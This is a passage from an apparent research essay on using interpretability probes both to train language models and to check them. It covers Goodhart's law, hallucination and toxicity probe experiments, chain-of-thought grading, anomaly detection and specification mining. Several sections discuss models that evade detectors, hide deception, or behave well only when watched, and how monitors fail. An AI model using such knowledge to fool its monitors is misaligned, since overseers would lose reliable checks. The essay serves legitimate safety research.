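*BLOCK-EM* provides some independent support for this claim, since misalignment returned when training continued long enough. But the method worked well before that point, so restricting a known feature may be enough for a short round of fine-tuning. The two experiments also used different restrictions, and neither shows how quickly a large model would relearn pirate speech.

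Goodfire says that other algorithms can make the selection without "fighting" the training process, and that training has not so far bypassed some of its methods. These claims rest on the company's own experiments. Some of those experiments use probes as rewards, which raises a separate dispute about whether the same tools can still check the result. McGrath lists preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing among the company's inspirations. Preventative steering fits the principle best of the three, because it supplies what the model needs to fit the data instead of blocking it. Concept ablation is harder to reconcile with the principle, because training still rewards the model for finding another route.

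Intentional design holds the training data and the developer's choice fixed, and makes the change in the weights conform to that choice. "Learn the maths but not the pirate speech" is a specification, but the developer can apply it only by using the feature labels, which are descriptions. If a feature labelled "pirate speech" also responds to ships and sailing, discarding its part of the update could stop the model from learning about navigation. McGrath acknowledges that the labels may also become outdated during training, because the meaning of a model's components can drift. Developers would therefore have to keep revising their descriptions to keep enforcing the same specification.

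## Whether an account can guide training and still serve as a check

Developers who use features to guide training also need to check whether the training worked. Rechecking the same features may not tell them, because training may have changed how well those features describe the network. Most experiments on this problem use probes, which are simpler than a whole set of labelled features.

Suppose a developer has a probe meant to detect hallucination, which is when a language model states something false as if it were true. If the developer uses the probe to monitor the model, and corrects the probe when it flags a true claim, the probe's readings are a description of the model. If the developer instead trains the model until the probe stops flagging its claims, a low reading is a specification for the model to meet. After training, the developer would like to use low readings as a description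 again, as evidence that the model hallucinates less.

### Goodhart's law and the held-out check

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a teacher drills pupils on the exact questions in an exam, their marks will rise but no longer measure how well they know the subject.

Machine-learning researchers guard against this by keeping some data out of training and using it only as a test set. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers should treat interpretability the same way. Ordinary alignment training may reward a model for merely appearing to have the right aims, so developers need a check that training has not influenced. Amodei concludes that, for high-stakes production models, developers should be very hesitant to train directly on features or circuits and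 should not consult interpretability tools too often in one run to decide what to change. Each consultation leaks a little information about the test into training, though much more slowly than direct training does.

Suppose 20 in every 100 training runs produce a deceptive model, and a held-out test catches 90 per cent of these with no false alarms. The test rejects 18 models and passes 82, of which 2 (about 2.4 per cent) are deceptive. Now suppose developers use the test in training instead, and this makes half of the deceptive models honest but leaves the other half deceptive and able to pass. All 100 models pass, and 10 of them are deceptive. Training has halved the number of deceptive models, but the test can no longer identify the rest, so whether the developers are better off depends on whether they have another test that can.

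*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) reviews experiments showing that training against a detector sometimes removes the unwanted behaviour and sometimes produces a model that evades the detector. The paper also notes that the practice is nicknamed "The Most Forbidden Technique".

Critics have applied this argument to Goodfire's intentional design. They worry that the company will help leading AI developers train on model internals and so spoil a test that everyone may need later. Some also expect developers to adopt any method that seems to stop bad behaviour unless someone has already shown that the method only hides it. In their view, developers should bear the burden of proof and have a detector known to be unaffected by a method before using it.

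### The case for training on internals

Researchers who defend this work reply that all training optimises a proxy. Approval from human raters is a proxy for helpfulness, and passing a set of tests is a proxy for writing correct code. Goodhart's law applies to both, but developers train on them anyway and try to limit the damage. These researchers argue that experiments should settle whether internals are a worse proxy than behaviour, and that a general ban on training on internals would prevent those experiments.

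Internals might even be a better proxy than behaviour, because some requirements are hard to state in terms of behaviour. Suppose two models both admit their mistakes throughout training, one because it is honest and the other because it has worked out that it is being watched. A reward based on their answers would be equally high for both, but a reliable reading of their activations could distinguish them. A developer could then reward a model for behaving well for the right reasons.

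The defenders also point out that training tends to take the easiest route to a better score, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. Whether it is will depend on the behaviour. Training a model to use fewer unnecessary error handlers in its code should also do less to weaken a test for deception than training it not to deceive.

Finally, it is not yet clear that interpretability works well enough to be the check Amodei wants. Researchers do not have lie detectors they trust, so a ban on training models on their internals would protect a test that may never be good enough. This is a good reason to try such training on small models, but a weaker reason to use it on important ones, since the test may improve. Amodei's advice is about production models, so the two sides disagree less than the nickname suggests.

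The argument about proxies leaves out one difference between behaviour and internals. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still look inside the model for signs that the training went wrong, but one who also trains on internals needs another way to check.

### Different tools for training and testing

Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, so sparse autoencoders would suit. A developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once before release, so the testing tools could be much slower. Goodfire's candidates for testing include activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model over a long period.

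One objection is that the tools may fail together. Suppose two tests each miss 10 per cent of deceptive models. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent will get past both, but if they miss the same models, 10 per cent still will. Developers can measure this overlap only on models they already know to be deceptive, such as those they made deceptive on purpose, and the overlap might grow once developers use one of the tests in training.

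Goodfire accepts that this limits the proposal. Its essay says that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information, and that a model might represent something in a form they are not flexible enough to read. Goodfire therefore has more hope for activation oracles and other highly expressive tools. But these tools bring back the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with non-linear maps, which were powerful enough to perform the network's computation themselves. An activation oracle could give a plausible answer that depends more on the oracle than on the model.

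### Training against toxicity

Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, to test what happens to probes after training. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions, and about 22 per cent of its responses were toxic too. Each probe was a linear classifier applied to the layer 20 activations, averaged over a whole response. They trained each one on 500 responses, which a separate program had labelled from their text.

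They used the probes in two ways. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and the probe picked the least toxic one, y⁺, and the most toxic one, y⁻. Training then adjusted the model to favour the first over the second by minimising the average of

−log σ(β log[π_θ(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

Here π_θ(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model gives to it, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. The probe was used to choose the two responses, but its score does not appear in the formula.

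The other method was supervised fine-tuning on the toxic comments themselves, which might be useful to a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone. The loss was

L_total = L_LM + λ p_probe(h)

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, h is the average activation and p_probe(h) is the probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity. The constant λ was 1. In this case the score is part of the loss, so the gradient passes through the probe and shows training how to change the activations to lower the score. The probe itself stayed fixed.

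The table shows the share of toxic responses after training and the accuracy of three kinds of probe: those used in training, others Wehner and Fritz held out, and new ones they trained afterwards. Accuracy is the probability that a probe ranks a toxic response above a non-toxic one.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier picks | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
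| DPO, one probe picks | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes pick | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 (not used) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Surprisingly, probes did worst on a model that Wehner and Fritz had trained without any probes. If this result holds up, keeping probes out of training is not enough to keep them accurate, so a developer who follows Amodei's advice still has to recheck them after every round of training.

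Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with a probe gives the model an incentive to preserve the features that the probe reads. This is hard to reconcile with the DPO formula, because the model receives only pairs of texts, whether a probe or a text classifier picked them. The results are also noisy, because they come from one training run per method. The toxicity rates are based on 100 comments, so the gap between 38 and 35 per cent is three responses.

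That small gap makes the fine-tuning experiment a weak test of Goodhart's law. The probe used in training lost some accuracy, as the law predicts, and a new probe recovered it. But the penalty barely changed the model's behaviour, so the experiment does not show what would happen to the probes under a penalty strong enough to change it.

Toxicity is also an easy case because it is visible in the text. A text classifier could label new responses after training, so Wehner and Fritz could train new probes and measure how well all the probes worked. A new probe for hidden motives would require examples labelled with the model's real motives, and the probes being checked might be the only source of those labels. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they cannot tell whether DPO removed toxic reasoning or only toxic responses.

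### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire's main evidence is a method for reducing hallucinations, which Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) present in *Features as Rewards*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Checking facts by web search is slow and expensive, so they trained probes to imitate the verdicts of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that could search the web. The method has four steps:

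1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer by Gemma-3-12B-IT, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.
2. If the second probe flags a claim, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response, and a further probe uses the copy's activations to score the retraction or correction.
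4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The original model also judged whether each response was legible and on topic, and the reward was the product of these judgements and the probe's score. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, and that having Gemini check every response would have cost about $344,000.

After 360 training steps, the whole system hallucinated 58 per cent less than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Another 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves, after the system had picked the best of 32 attempts. Only 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less without these interventions. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per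 answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce hallucinations by saying less. Goodfire's article about the study, also called *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting corrections reduced hallucinations by 24.9 per cent even with the untrained model, so much of the 58 per cent reduction is evidence for monitoring and not for training on probes.

The reward probes still worked after training, which is the more relevant result for the dispute. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 responses, reading activations first from the frozen copy and then from the trained model, and the rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same. Goodfire concludes that the model's behaviour was far easier to change than its representations. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and Prasad and colleagues say more training might change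 the outcome.

They also tested the hallucination-detection probes, which were not part of the reward. On the trained model, 88 per cent of the claims these probes flagged were hallucinations, but the probes missed 39 per cent of all hallucinations. Training may not have caused the misses, because in this test the probes also had to locate the claims without Gemini.

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and helped judge the final answers. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the probes will learn to accept such claims, training may encourage them, and the evaluation will count them as correct. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the judgements by hand, which reduces this risk. An evaluation that shared no tools with the training would reduce it further.

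### What the frozen copy gives up

The frozen copy separates the reward from the trained model's activations. With π_θ(y) for the probability of a response y, and R(y) for the probe's score when the copy reads y, a basic form of reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction of the average of

R(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)

The gradient applies only to the probability of the response. The score for a given text stays the same even when the trained model's activations change. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses the same design to train a model that generates tasks, makes this point about its reward.

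For the same reason, the reward contains no information about why the trained model wrote the text. The frozen copy processes an honest answer the same way it processes an identical answer written to impress an observer. This doesn't matter much for factual accuracy, which is a property of the text. But one of the best arguments for training on internals was that they might reveal a model's reasons, and the design that best protects the probe gives up that advantage. It enforces a requirement on the trained model's outputs, even though that requirement comes from a description of the original model's internals.

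*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a similar probe on a frozen model to discourage reasoning that is only for show. On held-out examples, the probe's accuracy ranged from 0.924 to 0.991, depending on the type of problem. One outcome measure, the performativity ratio, is the share of the reasoning that the same frozen probe flags after training. A lower ratio shows that the probe flags less of the reasoning, but showing that the reasoning has become more faithful requires a measure that does not depend on the probe.

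### Separating the variables

Experiments that train on a probe differ in several ways that could affect whether the probe remains accurate, though people often discuss them as one method.

| Experiment | How the score affects training | Whose activations the probe reads in training | Probes tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | It picks pairs of responses | The original model's | Same, held-out and new |
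| Wehner and Fritz, fine-tuning | The gradient passes through the probe | Those of the model in training | Same, held-out and new |
| Prasad and colleagues | It is a reward | The frozen copy's | Same |

Wehner and Fritz's two methods differ in both middle columns and in their training data, so comparing them cannot show whether the gradient matters on its own. A reward based on the trained model's own activations would be an informative intermediate case. Prasad and colleagues also used a larger model, a different behaviour and more complex probes, so their success does not show that the frozen copy protected the probes.

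In all three experiments the probe stayed fixed during training. A developer could instead retrain it every hundred steps or so to keep it accurate as the model changes. Some researchers who otherwise favour this work are wary of that, because repeated retraining might push the model towards representations that no probe can read, whereas after training with a fixed probe, a new one would probably still work. None of the three experiments tested whether retraining has this effect.

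The result also depends on how one tests the probe afterwards. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to predict whether the answer to a problem was derivable, then applied it unchanged to later versions of the model. A score above zero meant "derivable". In ten runs that the study classes as collapsed, problems without a derivable answer received average scores between 2 and 13, so the original cutoff would misclassify the typical one. But derivable problems averaged between 22 and 27, and the probe still ranked the two kinds correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time.

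A new cutoff of 18 would separate those averages in every run. A researcher who reported only the ranking would conclude that the probe still worked, but an operator using the old cutoff would miss most of the problems that mattered. Choosing a better cutoff would require some newly labelled examples, as would training a new probe. A new probe's success would show that the information is still in the activations, but not that the old probe can still detect it.

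### Accurate probes that make poor rewards

Even a very accurate probe can fail as a reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained small Qwen models to solve arithmetic puzzles and found a linear probe that identified correct solutions almost perfectly. When they included the probe in the reward, performance collapsed. A program can check the puzzle answers, so the collapse was easy to see. With hallucinations or deception, a developer might have only a rising probe score to watch.

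The same thing can happen without any training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used features from a sparse autoencoder to choose among a robot's possible actions. The features were associated with success in a small pilot, and it was easy to find actions that scored much higher on them than random choices did, but the robot did not succeed more often. Like the AxBench probes, which detected concepts well but steered badly, these features were useful for describing the robot's behavior but not for improving it.

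The two results show that a probe's accuracy before training is not enough to justify using the probe as a reward. They don't contradict Goodfire's result, because the tasks and methods differ.

### Current practice

OpenAI applies the held-out argument to a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Developers read this text much as they read interpretability researchers' accounts, to find out what a model is doing and why. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 recommending that automated graders have no access to a model's reasoning. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

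One reason to be stricter about the chain of thought than about probes is that a model has only one chain of thought, while a developer who spoils a probe can try to train another on different data or a different layer. *Drop the Act* arguably does what the guidelines advise against, since its probe scores each step of the reasoning.

OpenAI has also broken this rule by accident, when some graders could see the reasoning of recent models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* presents evidence that this did not damage OpenAI's ability to monitor those models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. This is reassuring about those models, but it is weak evidence that deliberate and sustained grading would be safe.

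OpenAI also uses activations for monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the activations at every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If an alert points to a serious security violation and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The classifiers are therefore not part of the reward, but they can still influence training. If developers repeatedly pause a run, change it until the alerts stop, and then continue, they are using the monitor in the way Amodei's second recommendation warns about.

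It would help to know whether monitoring remains reliable as training continues. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it evaluates this during training and before deployment. It has also released data and code for some of its chain-of-thought tests so that other developers can track this in their own models.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's job is to analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. Debugging means changing the training in response to what its tools find, so Goodfire will have to consider how often it can do this before the tools stop being an independent check.

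### Results that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would need a behaviour that is hard to see in the outputs but whose true rate the researchers know. For example, they could train a model to lie about certain facts and record what it had learned. They could then try to remove the lying from several copies of the model, each with a different method: a reward based only on outputs, a gradient through a probe, a reward from the model's own activations, and a reward from a frozen copy. The copies should otherwise have the same training data and amount of training. The copy trained only on outputs is essential because the toxicity study suggests that probes can lose accuracy even when no one trains on them.

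Afterwards, the researchers would measure how often each copy still lied and how well several tools detected the remaining lies. The tools should include the original probe with its old cutoff, new probes, and tools of a different kind, such as activation oracles. The case for a strict held-out check would be much stronger if training on one probe left many lies in place and also made the other tools miss them. Goodfire's proposal would look much better if lying became rarer and at least one tool stayed accurate through long training on large models.

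Training on outputs might also remove the lies as well as training on a detector does. Developers would then have little reason to risk the detector by training on it, even if the risk turned out to be small. In the toxicity study, the text classifier reduced toxicity at least as much as the probes did, which Wehner and Fritz had expected because toxicity is easy to detect in text. The argument for training on internals depends on behaviours that are not easy to detect in text, where losing an independent check would also matter most to a developer.

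## Extracted accounts used as standards of correct behaviour

Developers who train a network against a probe have already decided what the network should do. When nobody has written down a requirement, developers can try to extract one from the system itself, assuming that what it usually does is what it should do. Software engineers tried this with ordinary programs before anyone applied it to neural networks.

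### Rules mined from running programs

A verification tool can search a program for errors only if someone gives it a formal statement of correct behaviour, which programmers have been reluctant to write. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) proposed inferring these statements from working programs, a method it called specification mining. The method assumes that a program that has passed some tests mostly behaves correctly, so its common behaviour is usually correct.

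Their first example is a program that communicates with other computers. It has to create a connection point called a socket, prepare it, accept connections, exchange data and finally close the socket. The program has a bug, because under one rare condition it stops without closing the socket. The miner works in four steps:

1. Record the calls that the program makes while it runs.
2. Group the calls that concern the same socket, and give the socket a standard name so that similar sequences look alike.
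3. Learn a diagram of which calls can follow which, and how often.
4. Delete the parts of the diagram that a run is unlikely to pass through.

If the rare condition does not arise during the recording, every recorded run closes the socket, so the mined rule requires the socket to be closed. A tool can then find the bug by treating this description of the recorded runs as a specification and checking every path through the program against it.

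The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, compares the method to taking a vote on what programs commonly do. A common bug can therefore be mistaken for correct behaviour. Ammons and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied programs that copy and paste text under X11, a system for displaying windows. The X11 manual has a rule, in English, about the timestamp a program must supply when it claims control of the selected text. The miner could not find this rule when it learned from all the programs together, because several of them broke it.

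An expert started with a rule that was mined from one program and looked right, then checked 15 other programs against it one at a time. Four fitted the rule as it stood when they were checked, and 11 did not.

| Why the program did not fit | Programs | What the expert did |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was too narrow | 6 | Extended the rule |
| The program had a bug | 2 | Kept the rule and reported the bug |
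| The program had a harmless reason to differ | 3 | Kept the rule and left the program out |

The checking tool reported a mismatch in all 11 cases, and the expert had to consult the manual to tell the harmless cases from the others. The three harmless programs used the selection for their own communication rather than for copying and pasting, so Ammons and colleagues concluded that the manual itself should make clear where its rule applies.

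They also explain why recorded runs alone cannot show which behaviour is correct. If the recordings may contain bugs, any set of recordings is compatible with any set of correct runs, so a miner has no basis for choosing a rule. They make the problem manageable by assuming that correct runs are likely and incorrect ones unlikely. This assumption, which does not come from the data, lets them infer what programs should do from what programs do.

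### Activation patterns as specifications

Writing a specification for an image classifier is even harder, because nobody can define a handwritten 1 in terms of pixels. Most work on verifying networks takes an image with a known label and requires the network to give that label to every image that differs only slightly from it. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that real images of the same digit differ far more than this, so such requirements covered none of their test images.

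They proposed using the network's own activations instead. In the networks they studied, a neuron is on if its value is positive and off otherwise. For one digit, let n be the number of training images and c_k the number for which neuron k is on. With a threshold δ close to 1, the activation pattern for the digit consists of two sets of neurons:

A = {k : c_k/n ≥ δ}

D = {k : c_k/n ≤ 1 − δ}

An image follows the pattern if every neuron in A is on and every neuron in D is off. Suppose there are 1,000 training images and δ is 0.99. A neuron that is on for 995 of them belongs to A, one that is on for 4 belongs to D, and one that is on for 600 belongs to neither. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, which makes it harder for an image to follow. The table shows the effect for the digit 1, which has 1,135 images in the test set.

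| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

Geng and colleagues then used Marabou, an automatic verifier, to check whether the network gives the right label to every possible input that follows the pattern. With F_j(x) for the network's score for digit j, the condition is

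F₁(x) − F_j(x) > 0 for every other digit j and every x that follows the pattern

Marabou proved this for δ = 0.99. The proof covers 84 per cent of the test images of the digit 1 and a vast number of untested inputs. Geng and colleagues suggest the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit.

However, the proof guarantees only that the network will output "1" whenever the pattern occurs, not that the image is a 1. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that a verified pattern classes as a 1. (It presumably comes from a different network or setting, since their counts for δ = 0.99 include no such image.) They suspect the label is wrong, because the image looks like a 1 to people too. That is a reasonable judgement, but they had to look at the image to make it, because the pattern can't show whether the label or the network is wrong.

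The researchers' response to failed checks also suggests that the patterns are descriptions. At δ = 1.00, they could construct inputs that followed the patterns of two different digits at once, which would make the patterns useless as definitions. They solved this by choosing δ = 0.99 and left the network unchanged.

Later work also adjusts the specification until the network satisfies it. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest pattern of neuron activations that still guarantees a label. Their most thorough method drops neurons from the pattern one at a time and uses the Marabou verifier to check whether the guarantee still holds. It restores a neuron if Marabou finds a counterexample or takes longer than five minutes. For the digit 0, this reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised the share of test images it covered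 from 71.51 to 98.78 per cent. A faster method, which tests neurons in random groups, needed 33 calls to Marabou instead of 751 and covered 93.01 per cent.

A developer could turn such a pattern into a specification by rejecting any answer that does not follow it. Geng and colleagues tried something similar on VGG-19, a large image classifier. They altered images slightly so that the network misclassified them, and the patterns rejected every altered image. But the patterns covered only about 40 per cent of the ordinary training images in each class, so a filter that relied on them would also reject most of the images it should accept. VGG-19 was too large for Marabou to verify, so these patterns came with no guarantee.

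*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) mines specifications from reference algorithms that manage computer systems and applies them to neural networks that do the same job. It points out that people can check these specifications against what they know about the field. A network that violates one has departed from an external standard rather than from its own usual behaviour, although a flaw that the reference algorithms share could still become part of that standard.

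### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A network may reach a familiar answer in an unfamiliar way. Suppose a model predicts what a camera in a vault will show, and the camera has always shown a diamond because the diamond was there. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the model may make the same prediction for a different reason. Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect such changes, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

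Christiano distinguishes two explanations of the model's usual predictions. According to the teleological explanation, the model predicts a diamond because its developers trained it to match reality, and the diamond did stay in place. The mechanistic explanation refers only to the weights and the inputs. Anomaly detection uses the mechanistic explanation, because the teleological one is the same whether or not a thief is in the vault. Mark Xu says on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the method is meant for problems that people cannot measure in the output.

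A talk called *Heuristic Arguments* outlines one way to use an explanation of a model as a standard for its behaviour. Researchers look for features that explain why the model earns a high reward on ordinary inputs, then use only those features to predict its reward on a new input. If, for example, the model earns 0.9 on the new input but the features predict 0.4, the usual explanation does not account for the high reward, so the researchers flag the output.

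The usual account does not have to be human-readable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that a detector that can tell mechanisms apart might work without a satisfactory description of any of them. Current tools such as sparse autoencoders identify which features are active but not which mechanisms in the weights produced them.

Researchers have tested simpler detectors on "quirky" language models, which they train to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted a detector without showing it any of Bob's examples. It ran a probe on every layer, collected the readings into a list x, and recorded the average μ and the covariance Σ of these lists over Alice's easy questions. The anomaly score of a new question is its distance from the average, adjusted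 for how much the readings normally vary:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With a single probe, the score is the number of standard deviations between a reading and the average. If the readings average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 4 scores 4.

The test was to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. EleutherAI, a research organisation, reports that a simple technique ranked a pair of examples correctly 95 per cent of the time on average. In later, broader tests, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many kinds of detector and found that some did well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They think the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs further work before high-stakes use.

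All these detectors need examples of normal behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) calls these examples the trusted set, and measures how much a new output depends on the same weights as the trusted outputs. Somebody has to choose the examples, and if a few of the trusted recordings from the vault show the thief's photograph, the detector will treat tampering as normal. The miner had the same problem when it learned from programs with bugs.

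A flag is weaker evidence of a fault than a failed specification, because it shows only that the usual account does not cover an output. The output may still be a good response to a new situation. Johnston and colleagues suggest that developers could investigate flagged cases or discard them. Developers who investigate are still using the account as a description, and they may extend it when they find nothing wrong. If they instead discard every flagged output without looking, they are using the account as a specification, because they accept the network's answers only when it behaves normally.

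### Compact proofs

An account can also help to establish that a network is correct without setting the standard of correctness. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Arithmetic settles the right answer, whatever goes on inside the network. The aim was to prove a statement of the form

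accuracy of the network over all lists ≥ b

with b as high as possible.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) lists. This gives the exact accuracy, on average 99.92 per cent, and requires no understanding of the network. But the number of lists grows too quickly with their length for the method to be much use elsewhere. There would be more than a billion billion lists if each had ten numbers instead of four.

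Gross and colleagues therefore studied how the networks work. Each has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

Gross and colleagues' intermediate proof uses only part of this account. Because of the way an attention head averages its inputs, they can prove that the network is right about a list such as 10, 25, 40, 30 if it is right about certain simpler lists. These also have 40 as their largest number and 30 in last place, but contain at most one other number from the original, as in 10, 10, 40, 30. There are far fewer of these to check, and the work grows with the cube of the range of numbers. The shortest proofs, which they call sub-cubic, rely on the whole account.

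| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder limit on one error | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. The best sub-cubic proof takes 16 times less computation than the cubic proof, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. Every row covers the same networks, which get almost every list right, so the lower guarantees reflect what each proof leaves unexplained.

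The guarantees fall because a proof has to use the worst case for any part of the network that the account does not explain. Suppose a network's score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number y, which is either 1 or 2. The first part is 0 when y is 1 and 10 when y is 2, and the second is the reverse, so the sum is always 10. But a proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately can guarantee only 0 + 0 = 0. If researchers know that the second part depends mainly on y, they can add its average for each y to the first part before looking for the lowest value, which raises the guarantee to 10. The proof in the fourth row of the table omits this step, and adding it doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

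Some errors have no structure that researchers can use in this way. Small errors in different components of a network mostly don't reinforce one another, but a proof has to allow for all of them doing so. Gross and colleagues found that the worst-case error could be orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Their network had only one attention layer and no MLPs, and they expect this gap to be a serious obstacle in networks with many layers.

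A wrong account can lower the guarantee but cannot make it false, because the proof checks the account against the weights and reduces the guarantee to allow for any discrepancy. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees were also higher for networks that fitted the account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which discusses this work and two later papers on the method, recommends using such proofs to grade explanations. An accurate explanation allows a tighter bound, and a simple one allows a shorter proof.

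If a proof gives a weak guarantee, researchers have reason to revise the account but not the network. The account remains a description, and the specification is the rule that the output should be the largest number. This separation is the method's main attraction, but it is possible only where someone can state the requirement mathematically, and nobody can yet do that for most of what people want from a chatbot.

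### Can a network malfunction relative to its circuit?

Suppose a company trains a network to mark emails to its support desk as urgent. Researchers find a circuit that detects deadlines, and write the account "mark an email as urgent if it mentions a deadline". The account correctly predicts the network's output on 95 of 100 test emails. The other five mention deadlines that have already passed, and the network does not mark them as urgent.

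The researchers could decide that their account is incomplete and change it to "mark an email as urgent if it mentions a deadline that has not passed", which fits all 100 outputs. Or the company could decide that the network made five errors, since a customer whose deadline has passed may need help even more.

The score of 95 out of 100 favours the company by the miner's vote, but that vote is less informative here than it was for the X11 programs. Those programs came from different programmers who were trying to follow the same manual, so a mistake in one was not necessarily a mistake in the others. All 100 outputs come from one set of weights, and a fault in those weights could affect 95 of them as easily as five. Other circuits may also predict the same 95 outputs, and one of them might match the network on the other five emails too.

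Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives a more general reason why we cannot decide the matter from the outputs. Kripke defines a function, "quus", that gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose a machine has added small numbers correctly for years and then gives 5 for 68 + 57. It may be a broken adding machine or a working quus machine. Further outputs would not help, because either explanation could always account for them. Kripke concludes that what counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer meant the machine to do, not on the machine alone. Similarly, the 100 outputs fit both a network that detects live deadlines perfectly and one that detects all deadlines with five failures.

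Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, argues against Turner that a program does not need a purpose. A program written to compute one function may compute another and still be a good statement of an algorithm. He also cites work by Jeff Buechner suggesting that it may be logically impossible to determine which function a program is supposed to compute. The researchers can still describe the email network completely without saying what it is for. But the company cannot call the five outputs errors on the basis of that description, so it needs a standard from somewhere else.

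Kripke's own candidate for the standard is the designer's intention, but his argument about meaning casts doubt on it. He argues that nothing in a person's past behaviour or mental history settles whether they meant addition or quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for theories that base a device's function on its designer's mental states. The company's developers may never have thought about deadlines that had passed, and if so, their memories would not show what they intended for the five emails.

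Turner's view avoids part of this difficulty, because he looks at how people use a definition and not at what they were thinking. If the company wrote down "mark every email that mentions a deadline" and tests its networks against that rule, the five outputs are malfunctions. If it wrote only "mark urgent emails", the rule has a gap that somebody has to fill. Rapaport describes a similar case, in which he followed his wife's instructions for a restaurant's morning paperwork and banking. They left out some details, and he had to know what the tasks were for before he could work out the missing steps.

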